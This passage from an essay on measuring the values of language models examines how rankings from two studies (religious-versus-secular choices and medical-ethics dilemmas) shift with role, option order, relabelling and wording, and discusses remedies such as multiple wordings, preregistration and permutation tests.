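Every figure was significantly above chance, but that comparison is not enough. Different themes and roles used different scenarios, so even a model with perfectly stable values would change rank somewhat. Didenko and colleagues swapped scenarios between conditions to estimate how closely the rankings could match if values were perfectly stable. On the religious-or-secular axis, the average correlation between themes reached 95% of that estimated maximum, while the correlation between roles reached only 62%. Although the two values of W are almost the same, only the result for themes is compatible with complete stability.

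Rankings were more stable at the top of the table than in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role on both axes, but models in the middle moved by 9 to 14 places out of 20. For example, gpt-oss-120b went from 4th to 18th on the religious-or-secular axis. The study supports conclusions about models at the extremes, but I wouldn't rely on it to say which of two models in the middle is more secular.

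The scores themselves also changed with the model's role. Models chose the freer or more secular option 57% of the time when acting as agents and 80% of the time when judging someone else. A researcher who tested one endpoint as an agent and an identical copy as a judge could find a gap of more than 20 percentage points between them.

A stable ranking can also be wrong. Didenko and colleagues always presented the options in the same order, and the freer or more secular option came second in 129 of the 141 scenarios that an automatic check could classify. A model that tends to choose the second option would therefore score high in every role, theme and language. An earlier pilot found no substantial effect of order, but its details are missing. Didenko and colleagues also didn't test other wordings of the scenarios.

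### New labels for the same choices

The clinical study by Chandak and colleagues isolates the instrument's effect especially well because they changed the labels on the options while keeping every decision the same. They wrote 50 medical dilemmas with two reasonable recommendations each, and labelled each recommendation as promoting, violating or neutral towards each of four values: autonomy, beneficence (doing good), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. They then used a statistical model to estimate, from the choices and labels, how much weight each decision-maker gave to each value.

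Eight other physicians then labelled the options again without seeing the original labels. Pairs of physicians agreed on a label 59% of the time on average. The researchers replaced the 38 of 400 labels for which a majority favoured a different one, then estimated the weights again. The full order of the four values stayed the same for only 2 of the 12 models, and the top value stayed the same for 6. Random orders would have preserved the full order for 0.5 models and the top value for 3, on average. The inferred priorities were therefore more stable than chance would produce, but too unreliable to describe a particular model with confidence.

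The ranking of models by distance from the physicians was more stable. The old and new rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.788, so 7 of the 66 pairs of models switched places. To see how much more the ranking could change, Chandak and colleagues randomly changed labels to neutral. The average correlation with the original ranking was 0.791 when they changed 5% of the non-neutral labels and 0.55 when they changed 30%, which means about 15 of the 66 pairs switched places.

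Removing so few labels had such an effect partly because some models were nearly tied. DeepSeek Chat, Llama 4 Maverick and Ernie 4.5 VL were at distances of 0.0933, 0.0940 and 0.0947 from the physicians, so almost any change could reorder them. After the physicians relabelled the options, Gemini 3 Pro and Mistral Large were still closest, and GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Sonar Pro were still furthest.

The same study also tested the effect of wording. Answers departed from the model's usual choice 3% of the time with the original text, below 9% when the sentences about values were paraphrased, and 23% when their meaning was reversed. Like planted pairs of statements, this test shows that a measure responds more to a change in content than to a change in phrasing.

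### Remedies and their limits

Asking a question in several wordings is usually better than repeating one wording. Suppose wording contributes a variance of 4 to an answer and rerunning the same wording contributes 1. With m wordings and n repeats of each, the variance of the average is 4/m + 1/(mn). Twenty repeats of one wording give a variance of 4.05, while one answer to each of twenty wordings gives 0.25. Didenko and colleagues cite a similar calculation by Žatuchin, in which going from 1 to 20 repeats raised a reliability measure only from 0.347 to 0.365.

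Averaging over wordings doesn't remove a fault they all share, such as always putting the same option second. It can also hide differences between them. GPT-4o's average over the original and "permissible" versions of the trolley question is about 57%, which doesn't describe its answers to either one. The researcher should therefore report the spread across wordings as well, and still has to decide which wordings count as the same question.

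As with the choice of grain, fixing the measure in advance prevents a researcher from trying many and reporting the one she likes. If she tried ten independent measures on endpoints that didn't really differ, she would have about a 40% chance of finding at least one difference significant at the 5% level. Besides the formula, she should fix the probes, the wordings, the number of runs and the treatment of refusals. But planning ahead doesn't correct a flawed instrument. A researcher who had committed in advance to the original trolley question would still have found the misleading gap between GPT-4o and the other models. A small pilot on separate runs can reveal such problems before the plan is final.

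Reporting all reasonable measures shows how much the result depends on the choice of measure. In their main analysis, Chandak and colleagues found four language models further from the physicians' average than 95% of physicians were. When they used another statistical model, eight language models each had a probability above 85% of being that far away. However, agreement among analyses is reassuring only if they differ in the ways that matter. Didenko and colleagues' conclusions held across 48 ways of processing their data, but all 48 used the same answers to the same wordings, with the options in the same order.

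Reporting many measures also brings back the risk that one of them shows a large gap by chance. A permutation test can allow for this. For each shuffle of the labels, the researcher calculates the gap by every measure, divides each gap by its typical size under shuffling, and keeps the largest. She then checks how often the largest scaled gap in the shuffled data matches or exceeds the largest in the real data. If it rarely does, the starting values probably made a difference by at least one measure, but she still has to argue that this is the measure that matters for her purpose.
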